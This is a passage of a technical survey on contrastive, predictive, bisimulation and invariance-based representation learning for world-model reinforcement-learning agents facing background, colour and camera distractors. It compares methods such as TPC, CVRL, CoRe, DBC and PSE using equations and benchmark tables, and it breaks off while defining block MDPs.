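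Reconstruction would be trivial if TaskSense masked out the whole image, and one of its penalties even favours keeping less of the image. An inverse-dynamics loss prevents this, because the model cannot predict the agent's actions from an empty image. Without this loss, the masks became diffuse and performance dropped substantially. The loss also brings the weakness described above. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat whatever helps to predict actions as relevant to the task, which need not be true.

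TaskSense was compared with DreamerV3 on six control tasks, with five runs of 500,000 steps each. The distracting version showed a random DAVIS video frame behind the robot at every step but didn't change the camera or colours. TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 397. Nearly all of the gain came from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Both agents failed on Cartpole and Hopper, and both did well on Walker Stand.

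Without distractors, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Islam and Huber write that their model matches DreamerV3 in this setting, but on Walker Run it scored 474 against DreamerV3's 724. TaskSense scored higher on Walker Run with distractors (531), which is hard to explain if the masks only remove irrelevant content.

When Islam and Huber replaced TaskSense's random masks with deterministic ones, performance dropped significantly. They explain that random masks show the model many partial views of the same scene, much as augmentation would. TaskSense's robustness may therefore come partly from varied training images, not just from selecting the right regions. The experiments also don't test sequential video, where StarWM's masks lost the Reacher target.

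R2-Dreamer plans in imagination without a decoder, which contradicts Islam and Huber's argument for keeping one, that a world model needs it for such planning. The better argument for a decoder is the training signal it provides, and the Reacher results show how much of that signal a model can lose by selecting the wrong regions.

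## Temporal predictive coding: contrasting what can be predicted

A contrastive loss can replace Dreamer's decoder in two ways. A static contrast, used by CVRL (2020), matches the latent state with the image it came from. A temporal contrast, used by TPC (2021), matches the latent state with the earlier states and actions that should predict it. Newer agents outperform both, but CVRL and TPC still show most clearly what each contrast encourages an encoder to keep and what trouble a predictable background causes.

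### CVRL: matching a state with its own image

*Contrastive Variational Reinforcement Learning for Complex Observations* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) keeps Dreamer's RSSM, reward prediction and KL term and replaces only the image term of the loss. Its model, CVRL, maximises a lower bound on the mutual information $I(s_t; o_t)$ between the latent state $s_t$ and the current image $o_t$. Each latent state has to score higher with its own image than with every other image in the training batch. These negatives come from other sequences and from other moments of the same sequence.

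In theory, this objective rewards the same content as reconstruction does. Ma and colleagues derive their loss from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)\big] = I(s_t; o_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t)\big].$$

The left side is what a decoder maximises, and the last term does not depend on the model. A latent state that maximised either quantity perfectly would keep everything in the image, including the background. In practice, the contrastive bound requires much less detail. Once the latent state can identify the right image in the batch, also recording every leaf in a background video does not raise the bound.

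Ma and colleagues placed natural videos behind ten control tasks and trained each agent for 5 million steps. CVRL's average return over the ten tasks was 727, compared with 112 for Dreamer. CVRL also trains its actor on real experience and refines its actions by search, so the contrastive loss might not have caused the difference. But CVRL averaged only 151 when Ma and colleagues put a decoder back and left the rest of the agent unchanged, and 202 when reward prediction was the only training signal for the latent state. Videos still lowered CVRL's return considerably on some tasks, such as Cartpole Swingup, where it fell from 863 with a plain background to 414. On Cheetah Run with videos, the version that learned only from rewards did slightly better than CVRL.

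### TPC: matching a state with its past

Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, proposed a different quantity. Their encoder $E$ turns each image into an embedding $s_t = E(o_t)$, and training maximises a lower bound on

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} I\big(E(o_t);\; E(o_{<t}), a_{<t}\big),$$

where $o_{<t}$ and $a_{<t}$ are all earlier images and actions in the sequence. A feature adds to this sum only if the past helps to predict it. The position of a robot's leg qualifies, because it follows from earlier positions and motor commands. A background that changes at random with every frame does not. A background that drifts smoothly does qualify, and so does one that stays the same throughout a sequence but differs between sequences.

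The positive pair consists of an embedding and its own history. The negatives combine the same embedding with the histories of unrelated sequences. As the score, TPC uses the probability density $F$ that the RSSM's forecast assigns to the embedding, so for sequence $i$ in a batch of $K$ the bound is the average of

$$\ln \frac{F\big(s_t^{(i)} \mid s_{<t}^{(i)}, a_{<t}^{(i)}\big)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} F\big(s_t^{(i)} \mid s_{<t}^{(j)}, a_{<t}^{(j)}\big)}.$$

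The contrast therefore trains the same network that later generates the agent's artificial trajectories.

### Four loss terms and the danger of collapse

TPC maximises a weighted sum of four terms,

$$\lambda_1 \ell_{\text{tpc}} + \lambda_2 \ell_{\text{cons}} + \lambda_3 \ell_{\text{spc}} + \lambda_4 \ell_{\text{reward}},$$

with weights of 1, 0.1, 1 and 1 in scenes without distractors. The temporal term $\ell_{\text{tpc}}$ is the bound above, and $\ell_{\text{reward}}$ is the log-probability of the true reward given the embedding.

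The temporal term only compares histories with one another, so the network can rank the right history first and still forecast the next embedding badly. That would make the network useless for planning. The consistency term $\ell_{\text{cons}}$ corrects this by rewarding a high log-density $\ln F$ for the embedding that actually follows.

But the consistency term also rewards collapse. Suppose the encoder shrinks all its embeddings by a factor of 100 and $F$ narrows its bell curves to match. The ranking of the histories stays the same, so the temporal term does not change. But the density at the centre of each bell curve rises as the curve narrows. With TPC's 30 latent dimensions, $\ln F$ increases by $30 \times \ln 100$, or about 138 nats per step, although the model has learned nothing. Each further shrinking by a factor of 100 adds the same amount.

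Nguyen and colleagues first tried adding noise of a fixed size to the current embedding when computing the temporal term. Once the embeddings lie closer together than the size of the noise, the noise makes them indistinguishable and the temporal term falls. This did not reliably prevent collapse, so they added the static term $\ell_{\text{spc}}$, which contrasts an embedding with its own image, much as CVRL does. Its score is a bell curve of fixed width, so the encoder can raise the term only by spreading the embeddings out. That is the term's only intended purpose, but any visible difference between two images can raise it, including one in the background.

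They tested the two contrasts on three control tasks. The agent failed on all three without the temporal term, and removing the static term made training unstable and collapsed the embeddings. During training, $F$ receives exact embeddings, but in the artificial trajectories it receives its own imprecise forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add noise to its inputs, in proportion to the uncertainty that $F$ predicts. Performance dropped considerably when they left this noise out.

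### What Lemma 1 guarantees

In Lemma 1, Nguyen and colleagues also consider an ideal encoder, which maximises the temporal objective and produces embeddings that determine the reward exactly. They prove that an agent using these embeddings could not earn a higher expected return if it also had any other information about the images.

1. Take an agent that receives both the embeddings $s$ and some extra information $s'$ from a second encoder. Write its expected return as a sum over all possible trajectories. Since $s$ determines the reward, the images drop out of the sum, leaving $s$, $s'$ and the actions.
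2. The encoder is already optimal, so adding $s'$ cannot increase the mutual information between past and present. It follows that earlier values of $s'$ do not help to predict $s_t$ once the earlier embeddings and actions are known, and that $s'_t$ depends only on $s_t$ and chance.
3. The extra information thus affects the return only through the actions that the agent bases on it. It works like a die that the agent rolls before it acts.
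4. Some sequence of rolls gives a return at least as high as the average over all rolls. A policy that always acts as if those numbers had come up does not need the die, and does at least as well.

The lemma shows that the ideal encoder discards only useless information, but it does not show that the encoder discards all of it. An encoder that kept the whole image would also reach the maximum, because processing an image cannot add information about its past. Nguyen and colleagues say that TPC does not penalise nuisance information and that predictable information need not be relevant. Their argument for selectivity is that if an embedding lacks the capacity to hold everything, the objective favours what is predictable. The lemma also assumes a perfect optimum, whereas real training only raises a lower bound with a finite network and finite batches.

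*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, by Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), gives a closely related proof that an embedding that shares as much information as possible with the previous embedding and action is sufficient for optimal control under any reward function. Rakelly and colleagues also note the drawback that such an embedding retains predictable things that no task needs. The guarantee requires including the actions. In an example with four states, an objective without actions merges two states because they lead to the same next states equally often, although the agent has to act differently in each. The agent then earns half the optimal return. Inverse dynamics also lacks this guarantee, even with prediction of the immediate reward added.

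### Natural videos behind the robot

Nguyen and colleagues compared TPC with Dreamer, CVRL and DBC (a model-free bisimulation method) on six DeepMind Control tasks, with three random seeds each. Without distractors, TPC performed about as well as Dreamer on all but one task. The static contrastive loss in Dreamer's own ablation had not done this well. They then placed videos from the Kinetics dataset behind the robots, using different videos for training and testing.

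After a million steps with video backgrounds, Dreamer had not reached a meaningful score on any task. TPC clearly beat the other methods on two tasks and was level with CVRL on Walker Run and Cheetah Run. Every method failed on Hopper Hop and Cup Catch. Hopper Hop is very hard even without a video, and in both tasks the moving bodies are tiny compared with the background. After two million steps, TPC and CVRL had learned Cup Catch, but neither had learned Hopper Hop.

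The comparison with CVRL is less fair than the one with Dreamer. For the tests with videos, Nguyen and colleagues raised the weight of the reward loss for TPC and Dreamer to 1,000 on Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch and to 100 on the other four tasks, but left CVRL at its standard settings. A heavy reward loss pushes any encoder towards what matters for the task, so it may account for part of TPC's lead over CVRL. TPC also trained on batches of 250 sequences, five times as many as CVRL. Dreamer's failure is more informative because Dreamer had the same reward weights as TPC.

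In *DreamerPro*, Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) repeated the comparison between TPC and Dreamer, giving every model a reward weight of 1,000 in the video condition. They rebuilt TPC on newer Dreamer code, which improved its results. Their own model, also called DreamerPro, uses neither a decoder nor pairs of examples. It sorts images into clusters around 2,500 learned reference vectors and trains the latent state to predict the current image's cluster. The table gives average returns over three runs of a million steps, first without distractors and then with unseen driving videos.

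| Task | Dreamer | TPC | DreamerPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 840 / 30 | 782 / 444 | 897 / 349 |
| Cup Catch | 967 / 88 | 948 / 477 | 961 / 493 |
| Finger Spin | 559 / 10 | 524 / 655 | 811 / 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 721 / 82 | 503 / 462 | 873 / 641 |
| Walker Run | 737 / 35 | 222 / 161 | 784 / 394 |

TPC still outperformed Dreamer on all five tasks with video backgrounds. However, the videos were not the main reason for its low return on Walker Run, since it scored only 222 in the clean scene. Small drops, or even gains, in score when videos were added should also be interpreted cautiously, because the reward weight of 1,000 was used only with videos. DreamerPro did better than TPC on four of the five tasks, though it depends on randomly shifted training images.

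Deng and colleagues did not include CVRL, so their results do not show whether temporal contrast beats static contrast under equal conditions. The best evidence that it does is Nguyen and colleagues' ablation, where the agent failed without the temporal term. But the remaining static term was designed to spread out embeddings, and CVRL's static term might have done better.

### Random frames and the puzzle of natural video

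To check what TPC filters out, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the background with a random one at every step, so that only the robot was predictable. They then trained separate decoders to turn the finished embeddings back into images. The decoder for TPC's embeddings recovered the robot in detail but not the background, while the decoder for Dreamer's recovered most of the image but not the robot. Images decoded from a version of TPC with only the static contrast were largely unrecognisable. TPC was the only one of the three to learn the task.

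With random backgrounds, TPC succeeded even when the reward loss trained a separate network and could not influence the encoder, so temporal contrast alone was enough to remove the background. It was not enough with natural videos, where Nguyen and colleagues found it crucial for every model to learn the reward jointly with the embeddings.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma explains TPC's success with random frames but not with natural videos. A video of a street is partly predictable from one frame to the next, so the objective rewards storing it. They offer two possible explanations. Natural videos may contain a lot of unpredictable detail, which TPC discards. Alternatively, much of a video may be predictable in principle but too complicated for TPC's recurrent network, which in effect treats it as noise. If the second explanation is right, TPC's robustness depends partly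 on the weakness of its predictor, and a more capable network might store more of the background.

The reward loss is probably a third reason that TPC copes with moving backgrounds. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues put a simple, predictable moving pattern behind the robot, and TPC still clearly outperformed Dreamer. They report that a higher reward weight helps the encoder focus on the robot. A higher weight would help less when rewards are rare, and it ties the embeddings more closely to a single task.

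### Backgrounds that are fully predictable

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) later made the irrelevant part of the scene predictable by filling the background with a grid of 16 by 16 coloured squares. The time step and the agent's last action determined which of 2,500 grids appeared. On Cheetah Run, DreamerV3's return fell from 521 in the plain scene to 158 with the grids, because the model reproduced the grid accurately but not the cheetah. DreamerPro's return fell from 908 to 40 and Denoised MDP's from 763 to 7.

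Hutson and colleagues did not test TPC, but its objective would favour encoding these grids, since past actions and elapsed time predict them completely. Inverse dynamics would not filter them out either, because each grid reveals the action that preceded it. A model-free agent, DrQ-v2, did much better, with a return of 565. Hutson and colleagues' method keeps DreamerV3's decoder but gives more weight to errors on objects that influence the agent's actions. It reached 383, recovering only part of the lost return.

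In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) observed the failure in temporal contrast itself. They trained encoders on recordings of a grid-world and two shooting games, then froze them and trained agents on the embeddings. In theory, temporal contrast recovers the relevant state if the noise is independent from frame to frame. But when ten coloured diamonds moved along fixed paths, agents that used temporal contrast failed completely, because the diamonds alone were enough to identify whether two frames belonged together. Encoders trained to predict future images performed better, and an inverse-dynamics method still performed well. The recordings contained no actions or rewards, both of which TPC uses, so TPC might not have failed as badly.

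### Where the negatives come from

TPC takes its negatives from other sequences, and this choice is part of the problem. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) studied its effect using a dot that moves at random across a noisy image. They varied how quickly the noise changed and measured how well a probe could read the dot's position from the embedding. With negatives from other sequences, the error grew as the noise became slower. When the noise stayed fixed within each sequence, the embeddings encoded which sequence a frame came from, and the probe did little better than guessing. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) reports the same effect in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where embeddings trained with such negatives mainly encode the layout of the walls.

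Gulati and Nemenman then took the negatives from other moments of the same sequence. Fixed noise looks the same in all of these frames, so it cannot help the network pick out the right one. The error fell to about the level of a network trained directly on the dot's position, and a test with videos of a real pendulum gave the same result. The method worked least well when the noise changed on a timescale similar to the sequence length, though longer sequences reduced the error.

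For control, this remedy has a drawback that their experiments do not measure. In a task like Reacher, the target stays in place for a whole episode, so it cancels out just as fixed noise does, and the contrast would not train the encoder to record it. CVRL compromises by mixing both kinds of negative. Gulati and Nemenman also suggest mixing them, based on what the designer knows about the nuisance factors.

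### Penalising information directly

*RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) uses the penalty that TPC lacks. It trains an RSSM to predict rewards and limits how much information the model may take from each new image. The limit applies to the KL term, which mainly penalises unpredictable details. Because there is no decoder or contrastive loss, little in the training encourages the model to store predictable details either, unless they help to predict rewards. In a furnished room with two televisions playing random videos, a wheeled robot trained with RePo reached its goal in 62.5 per cent of trials, and one trained with Dreamer never did.

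RePo's robustness did not extend to visual conditions absent from training. Zhu and colleagues trained agents with static backgrounds, then switched the backgrounds to videos, and had to adapt the encoder with new data, including ten pairs of matching trajectories from the old and new scenes. Performance then recovered almost fully within 50,000 steps.

Moving distractors remain a problem for recent world models. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) reports that planning success fell substantially for every existing model tested when the models were trained in clean scenes and then tested with moving distractors. Training with the same level of distraction as in the test did not reliably restore planning success.

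## CoRe: contrastive prediction under background, colour and camera changes

TPC's tests changed only the background. Srivastava and colleagues at Apple tested a similar idea in 2021 with the background, colours and camera position all changing at once. Their model, CoRe (contrastive recurrent state-space model), predicts the embedding of the next image and never reconstructs pixels. Unlike PlaNet and Dreamer, CoRe uses its world model only to produce a latent state. Its actor and critic learn from real experience with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. CoRe's scores therefore measure how useful the latent state is for control, and are only weak evidence of how well the model makes long forecasts.

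### Predicting the embedding before the image arrives

CoRe uses an RSSM like Dreamer's. Before the new image arrives, the model samples a forecast $\hat z_t$ from the prior, and a small network $g$ turns this forecast and the memory $h_t$ into a predicted image embedding, $y_t = g(h_t, \hat z_t)$. When the image arrives, the encoder computes its actual embedding $e_t$, a vector of 50 numbers, and the model uses it to sample the corrected state $z_t$ from the posterior. The reward predictor, the actor and the critic use $h_t$ and $z_t$.

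Dreamer's decoder reconstructs each image from the posterior, which already contains information from that image. A model with poor forecasts can still reconstruct the image well, so only the KL term trains it to predict. CoRe computes $y_t$ from the prior, before the image has had any influence. Matching $y_t$ to $e_t$ therefore itself trains the model to predict, and the KL term only adds regularisation.

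This should make CoRe less sensitive to the KL weight $\beta$. To check, Srivastava and colleagues used five values of $\beta$ to train both CoRe and a version that predicts from the posterior. The posterior version's scores varied more. CoRe performed reasonably even with $\beta = 0$, though not at its best.

Recent models still use this design. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts the next embedding from the memory before the image arrives. NE-Dreamer, introduced in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), also predicts the next embedding. It outperformed DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro on four Rooms tasks with equal model size and computation.

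### A contrastive loss in both directions

CoRe's world model minimises

$$L_c + \beta L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \alpha_r (r_t - \hat r_t)^2 + \alpha_a \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2,$$

with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\alpha_r = \alpha_a = 1$. The KL term compares posterior and prior as in Dreamer, the third term penalises errors in the predicted reward, and the last is an inverse-dynamics loss on consecutive latent states. For sequence $i$ and time $t$, the contrastive loss is

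$$L_c = -\sum_{i,t} \ln \frac{e^{\lambda\, e_{i,t}^\top y_{i,t}}}{\sum_{i',t'} e^{\lambda\, e_{i,t}^\top y_{i',t'}}} \;-\; \sum_{i,t} \ln \frac{e^{\lambda\, e_{i,t}^\top y_{i,t}}}{\sum_{i',t'} e^{\lambda\, e_{i',t'}^\top y_{i,t}}}.$$

The first sum compares each real image's own forecast with every other forecast in the batch, and the second compares each forecast's own image with every other image. The loss therefore penalises both an image that fits many forecasts and a forecast that fits many images. The model learns the scale $\lambda$ during training. A batch contains 32 sequences of 32 steps, so each comparison has 1,024 candidates, and random guessing would give a loss of $\ln 1{,}024$, or about 6.9, in each direction.

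Srivastava and colleagues found that inverse dynamics sped up training, although in theory it adds nothing to a model that already predicts forwards. Removing both inverse dynamics and reward prediction made CoRe significantly worse. Restoring either one greatly improved performance on every task except Reacher, where reward prediction helped much more than inverse dynamics. This fits the StarWM results, where the masks lost the Reacher target until they were also trained through reward prediction.

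Rewards also influence CoRe's latent state through the critic, whose gradients reach the RSSM and the encoder. Blocking these gradients lowered performance on three of the six tasks, raised it on one and made little difference on two. Part of CoRe's robustness may therefore come from the rewards, as with TPC.

### Results with all three distractors

Srivastava and colleagues' main comparison uses the medium level of the Distracting Control Suite, where backgrounds, colours and camera positions change smoothly during each episode. One baseline is CURL (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020), a model-free agent with an added contrastive loss. CURL treats two random crops of the same short stack of frames as a positive pair and other stacks in the batch as negatives. It does not predict the future. In clean scenes, it nearly matched an agent with direct access to the simulator's state. But both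 crops show largely the same background, which helps to match them, so the loss does not push the encoder to discard it.

The table gives average returns over the six tasks after 500,000 steps. All agents trained on randomly cropped images.

| Agent | Recurrent | Contrastive loss | Learns dynamics | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | no | 89 |
| Recurrent SAC | yes | no | no | 198 |
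| Recurrent SAC with dynamics | yes | no | yes | 244 |
| CoRe with reconstruction | yes | no | yes | 147 |
| CURL | no | yes | no | 223 |
| Recurrent CURL | yes | yes | no | 232 |
| CoRe | yes | yes | yes | 480 |

The reconstruction variant is the most direct test of the training signal because it differs from CoRe only in predicting pixels instead of matching embeddings. Its return was 147, less than a third of CoRe's. It also did worse than recurrent SAC with dynamics, which has no visual training target.

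Recurrent CURL has memory and a contrastive loss but no prediction. It scored 232, within the margin of error of ordinary CURL's 223. Recurrent SAC with dynamics, which predicts within the latent state without a contrastive target, scored 244. Compared with recurrent SAC, learning dynamics added 46 points and CURL's contrastive loss added 34, while CoRe gained 282. Most of CoRe's advantage therefore comes from using the contrastive loss to train the predictions.

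CoRe did not score highest on every task. On Cartpole it scored 354, while recurrent SAC with dynamics reached 430. CoRe was still improving at 500,000 steps, and its average score rose to 684 after a million steps.

CoRe and CURL were almost level in clean scenes, with averages of 853 and 859, so the gap at the medium level comes from the distractors. The gap persisted at the hard level, where the colour and camera changes have a strength of 0.3 and training uses 60 videos. CoRe averaged 307 there, which is still far from solving the tasks, and CURL averaged 95.

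The tests used colours and camera positions from the same ranges as training, so the scores show that CoRe can handle new combinations within those ranges, but not whether it would handle stronger colour changes or camera angles outside them. Srivastava and colleagues also did not test agents trained only in clean scenes.

To see which parts of the image CoRe relied on, the researchers added a small network that multiplies each pixel by a learned weight between 0 and 1 before encoding. It didn't affect performance, so they used it only as a diagnostic. The weights suppressed the background and preserved the ball and cup, tiny objects of the kind a pixel loss tends to neglect.

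In a second simulator, Robosuite, two types of robot arm had to open a door while colours, lighting and, in some runs, the camera position changed between episodes. With camera images alone, CoRe did significantly better than recurrent CURL. When the agents also received the arm's joint measurements, CoRe did as well as recurrent CURL or better. In runs with these measurements, the pixel weights highlighted the door handle, the edges of the door and the base of the robot, which together show where the robot is in relation to the door. The agent did not need to find the arm in the image, because the measurements gave its position. The experiments did not use a real robot.

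### Bisimulation: similarity by future rewards

Another way to ignore a background is to define which states are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. If the background video affects neither the robot nor the reward, two images of the robot in the same pose are bisimilar even when their background videos differ.

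Exact equality is too strict for continuous movements, so researchers use a distance, the bisimulation metric:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ is the distribution over next states, and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The metric $d$ therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which is how it accounts for later rewards.

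*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduces DBC (deep bisimulation for control), an agent built on this idea. For each pair of images, DBC trains the distance between the two embeddings to equal the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next states. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the predicted next states are 0.2 apart and the discount is 0.99, the target distance is $0.3 + 0.99 \times 0.2$, or about 0.5. But until the agent finds a reward, an encoder that gives every image the same embedding satisfies this loss perfectly.

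In its original tests with natural videos behind the robot, DBC beat a reconstruction loss and a contrastive loss. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues also trained it with coloured circles drifting behind the robot and tested it zero-shot with natural videos. They report that it ignored the videos, although these were quite unlike the circles.

DBC did worse in later comparisons. When Srivastava and colleagues ran its published code with two DAVIS videos in training and 30 unseen ones in testing, it averaged only 190 over the six tasks. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) compared five methods of this type with two simpler baselines across 370 combinations of task and noise, and DBC consistently came last. Luo, Ni and colleagues, who wrote that paper, note that most earlier studies used grey background videos, which turned out to be little harder than clean scenes.

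Luo and colleagues then trained a separate encoder on the bisimulation-type loss alone, using six tasks with noisy measurements instead of images. The loss contributed little to filtering out noise. Predicting the next latent state and normalising the embeddings mattered more, and CoRe does both. Bisimulation has nevertheless returned in recent world models such as *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which adds it to a planner that predicts embeddings instead of pixels.

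### PSE: similarity by future actions

Rewards can also separate states in which an agent should act the same way. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which the agent must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. The obstacle's position and the floor height vary. The right moment to jump depends only on the distance to the obstacle, but the expected return of jumping depends on where the obstacle is, so bisimulation treats equivalent situations as different.

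Their method, PSE (policy similarity embeddings), replaces the reward difference in the metric with the difference between the best actions, now and in later states. For each state in one training environment, it finds the most similar state in another and uses the two as a positive pair in a contrastive loss. Agarwal and colleagues trained the agent on 18 versions of the jumping game and tested it on the other 268. With augmentation alone, it solved 51 per cent of them. Adding a bisimulation loss reduced this to 41 per cent, while adding PSE raised it to 87 per cent.

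PSE needs good policies before it can measure similarity. For the Distracting Control Suite, Agarwal and colleagues obtained them by training another agent for 500,000 steps in the training environments. The step count in PSE's scores "at 500,000 steps" excludes this earlier training, which gives PSE an advantage over CoRe in the comparison that follows.

### Two training videos or sixty

Srivastava and colleagues also ran tests in which only the background changed. They trained agents with either 2 or 60 DAVIS videos as backgrounds and tested them with 30 others. The table gives returns after 500,000 steps, listing the result for 2 training videos before the result for 60.

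| Task | CoRe | PSE | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 802 / 957 | 821 / 667 | 580 / 220 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 578 / 810 | 749 / 762 | 624 / 697 |
| Cheetah Run | 483 / 659 | 308 / 392 | 313 / 332 |
| Finger Spin | 743 / 978 | 779 / 829 | 851 / 847 |
| Reacher Easy | 610 / 843 | 955 / 943 | 416 / 302 |
| Walker Walk | 773 / 880 | 789 / 718 | 773 / 750 |
| Mean | 665 / 855 | 734 / 719 | 593 / 525 |

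CoRe improved on all six tasks with 60 training videos. Its average score with unseen background videos was 855, about the same as in clean scenes (853). Longer training did not make up for a lack of variety, since another 500,000 steps with two videos raised the average only from 665 to 682.

With more training videos, PSE's average fell slightly and CURL's fell by 68 points, mostly because of Ball in Cup and Reacher. An agent can learn from varied videos that backgrounds change while the task stays the same, but only if the training signal is designed to use that variation. With only two videos, PSE had a higher average than CoRe, largely because of Reacher and Cartpole. A designer with few training scenes and a working policy might therefore prefer PSE, while CoRe benefits more from additional scenes and does not need a policy in advance.

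### Recurrence and hard negatives

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues found that a contrastive loss performed poorly with natural videos. Srivastava and colleagues suspected that the encoder was the cause, because earlier work had used networks that had no memory and processed a few stacked frames at a time. They argue that a recurrent network provides better negatives.

A hard negative is a mismatched example that closely resembles the right one. Suppose a positive pair scores 2 and three negatives score −3 each. The InfoNCE loss is 0.02, so the network can learn almost nothing more from this comparison. If one of the negatives scores 1.8 instead, the loss rises to 0.61, and the network can lower it only by finding what distinguishes that negative from the positive.

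A recurrent network changes its memory only a little at each step, even early in training. Its predictions for neighbouring moments are therefore similar and serve as hard negatives for one another. If the background and camera position change, a network without memory may give two neighbouring frames quite different embeddings. It can then tell the frames apart without learning the small change in the robot's position.

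Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of CoRe that had no recurrence and received three stacked frames. It trained on the same kind of batches, so neighbouring frames were still available as negatives, but its scores dropped. This shows that CoRe needs recurrence, though hard negatives may not be the only reason. Memory can also help an agent follow a moving camera, and recurrence improved SAC without any contrastive loss.

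### Negatives from the same episode

A second experiment provides better evidence about the negatives. Srivastava and colleagues took them only from other moments of the same sequence, which reduced their number from 1,023 to 31 per comparison. Performance improved or held steady on five of the six tasks, the exception being Reacher. Contrastive methods often need large batches to get enough hard negatives, but on those five tasks a single sequence provided enough for CoRe.

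The agent failed on Reacher, which illustrates the drawback of Gulati and Nemenman's remedy for fixed noise. Because the target does not move during an episode, the contrastive loss discourages the latent state from retaining information about it.

*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* expresses the effect as a formula. Let $X$ be a state, $X_+$ a later state in the same episode, and $C$ everything that stays constant during the episode. If each state fully reveals $C$, then

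$$I(X; X_+ \mid C) = I(X; X_+) - I(X_+; C).$$

Negatives that share the same $C$ train the network towards the left side. The right side is the usual temporal objective minus the information about whatever stays constant. In Sokoban, $C$ includes the walls, but also the places where the boxes have to go.

Negatives from other episodes preserve such goals but can also preserve a fixed background, so CVRL mixes negatives from the same episode with negatives from other episodes. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* does the same by drawing several pairs from each trajectory in a batch, and two pairs per trajectory worked well in every setting tested. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) used the same technique for agents that explore without rewards. Negatives from the same episode helped most in a maze for a simulated humanoid and a difficult bin-picking task.

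The standard version of CoRe also mixes negatives, but takes only 31 of its 1,023 from the same sequence and the rest from other sequences. It still did poorly on Reacher. With easy distractors that change during the episode, it scored 340 at 500,000 steps, below the 428 of QT-Opt with random cropping. Srivastava and colleagues suggest larger batches for this task, since only other sequences contain different targets. But a fixed background, like the target, differs between episodes and stays constant within them, so no mixture of negatives can separate the two without another signal, such as the reward.

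## Block MDPs: finding features that predict equally well in every environment

Differences between training environments also help separate a target from its background. Suppose a robot performs the same task in two rooms with different wallpaper. A feature probably belongs to the task if it predicts the robot's next position equally well in both rooms, and probably doesn't if its relation to the next position changes from room to room. Research on causal inference explains why this works and what it requires.

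### Why causes predict equally well everywhere

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a property of causal models. If we know the values of all the direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of that outcome stays the same when other variables change. This can fail if the list of causes is incomplete, or if someone intervenes on the outcome itself or on a hidden variable that affects it.

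Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), uses this property in reverse. It tests every subset of the candidate variables on data from several environments. A subset passes if the outcome's distribution, given those variables, does not differ detectably between environments. The variables that appear in every passing subset are direct causes, with a controlled probability of error. In one of their examples, the activity of a gene varied more after experimenters had knocked out other genes, so the empty subset failed the test. The difference was no longer significant once the test accounted for the activity of a second gene.

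ICP works even if we don't know which variables differ between the environments, but some must differ. If all environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset of variables passes the invariance test, including the empty one. ICP selects only variables that appear in every passing subset, so it identifies no causes.

### A toy example

A robot at position $x$ moves by $a$, so its next position is $x + a$. The background brightness $b$ equals $x$ in environment 1 and $2x$ in environment 2. Predicting the next position as $x + a$ is correct in both environments. Predicting it as $b + a$ is also correct in environment 1, but in environment 2 it gives $2x + a$, which is off by $x$.

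If a model could measure position exactly, training on both environments would rule out brightness. A weighted sum $w_x x + w_b b$ equals $x$ in both environments only if $w_x + w_b = 1$ and $w_x + 2w_b = 1$, which makes $w_b$ zero. But encoders make errors, so suppose $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder measures it with an independent error of variance 0.1 but measures brightness exactly. The table gives the least-squares weights and the average estimate of $x$ in a third environment, where brightness is $3x$.

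| Fit | Weight on position | Weight on brightness | Estimate in environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 only | 0 | 1 | $3x$ |
| Both environments | 0.50 | 0.30 | $1.4x$ |
| Both environments, position only | 0.91 | 0 | $0.91x$ |

Across the two training environments, the fit that uses brightness has a mean squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for position alone. Ordinary training therefore selects the fit with brightness, and more data from the same two environments would not change that. In environment 3, its error rises to about 0.19, while that of the position-only fit stays at 0.09. An invariance test could have detected the problem in advance, because the fit with brightness gives an average estimate of $0.8x$ in environment 1 and $1.1x$ in environment 2.

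### What a block MDP is

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, apply this argument to reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A block MDP adds observations:

- The agent cannot see the state $s$ directly. The transition probabilities are $p(s' \mid s, a)$.
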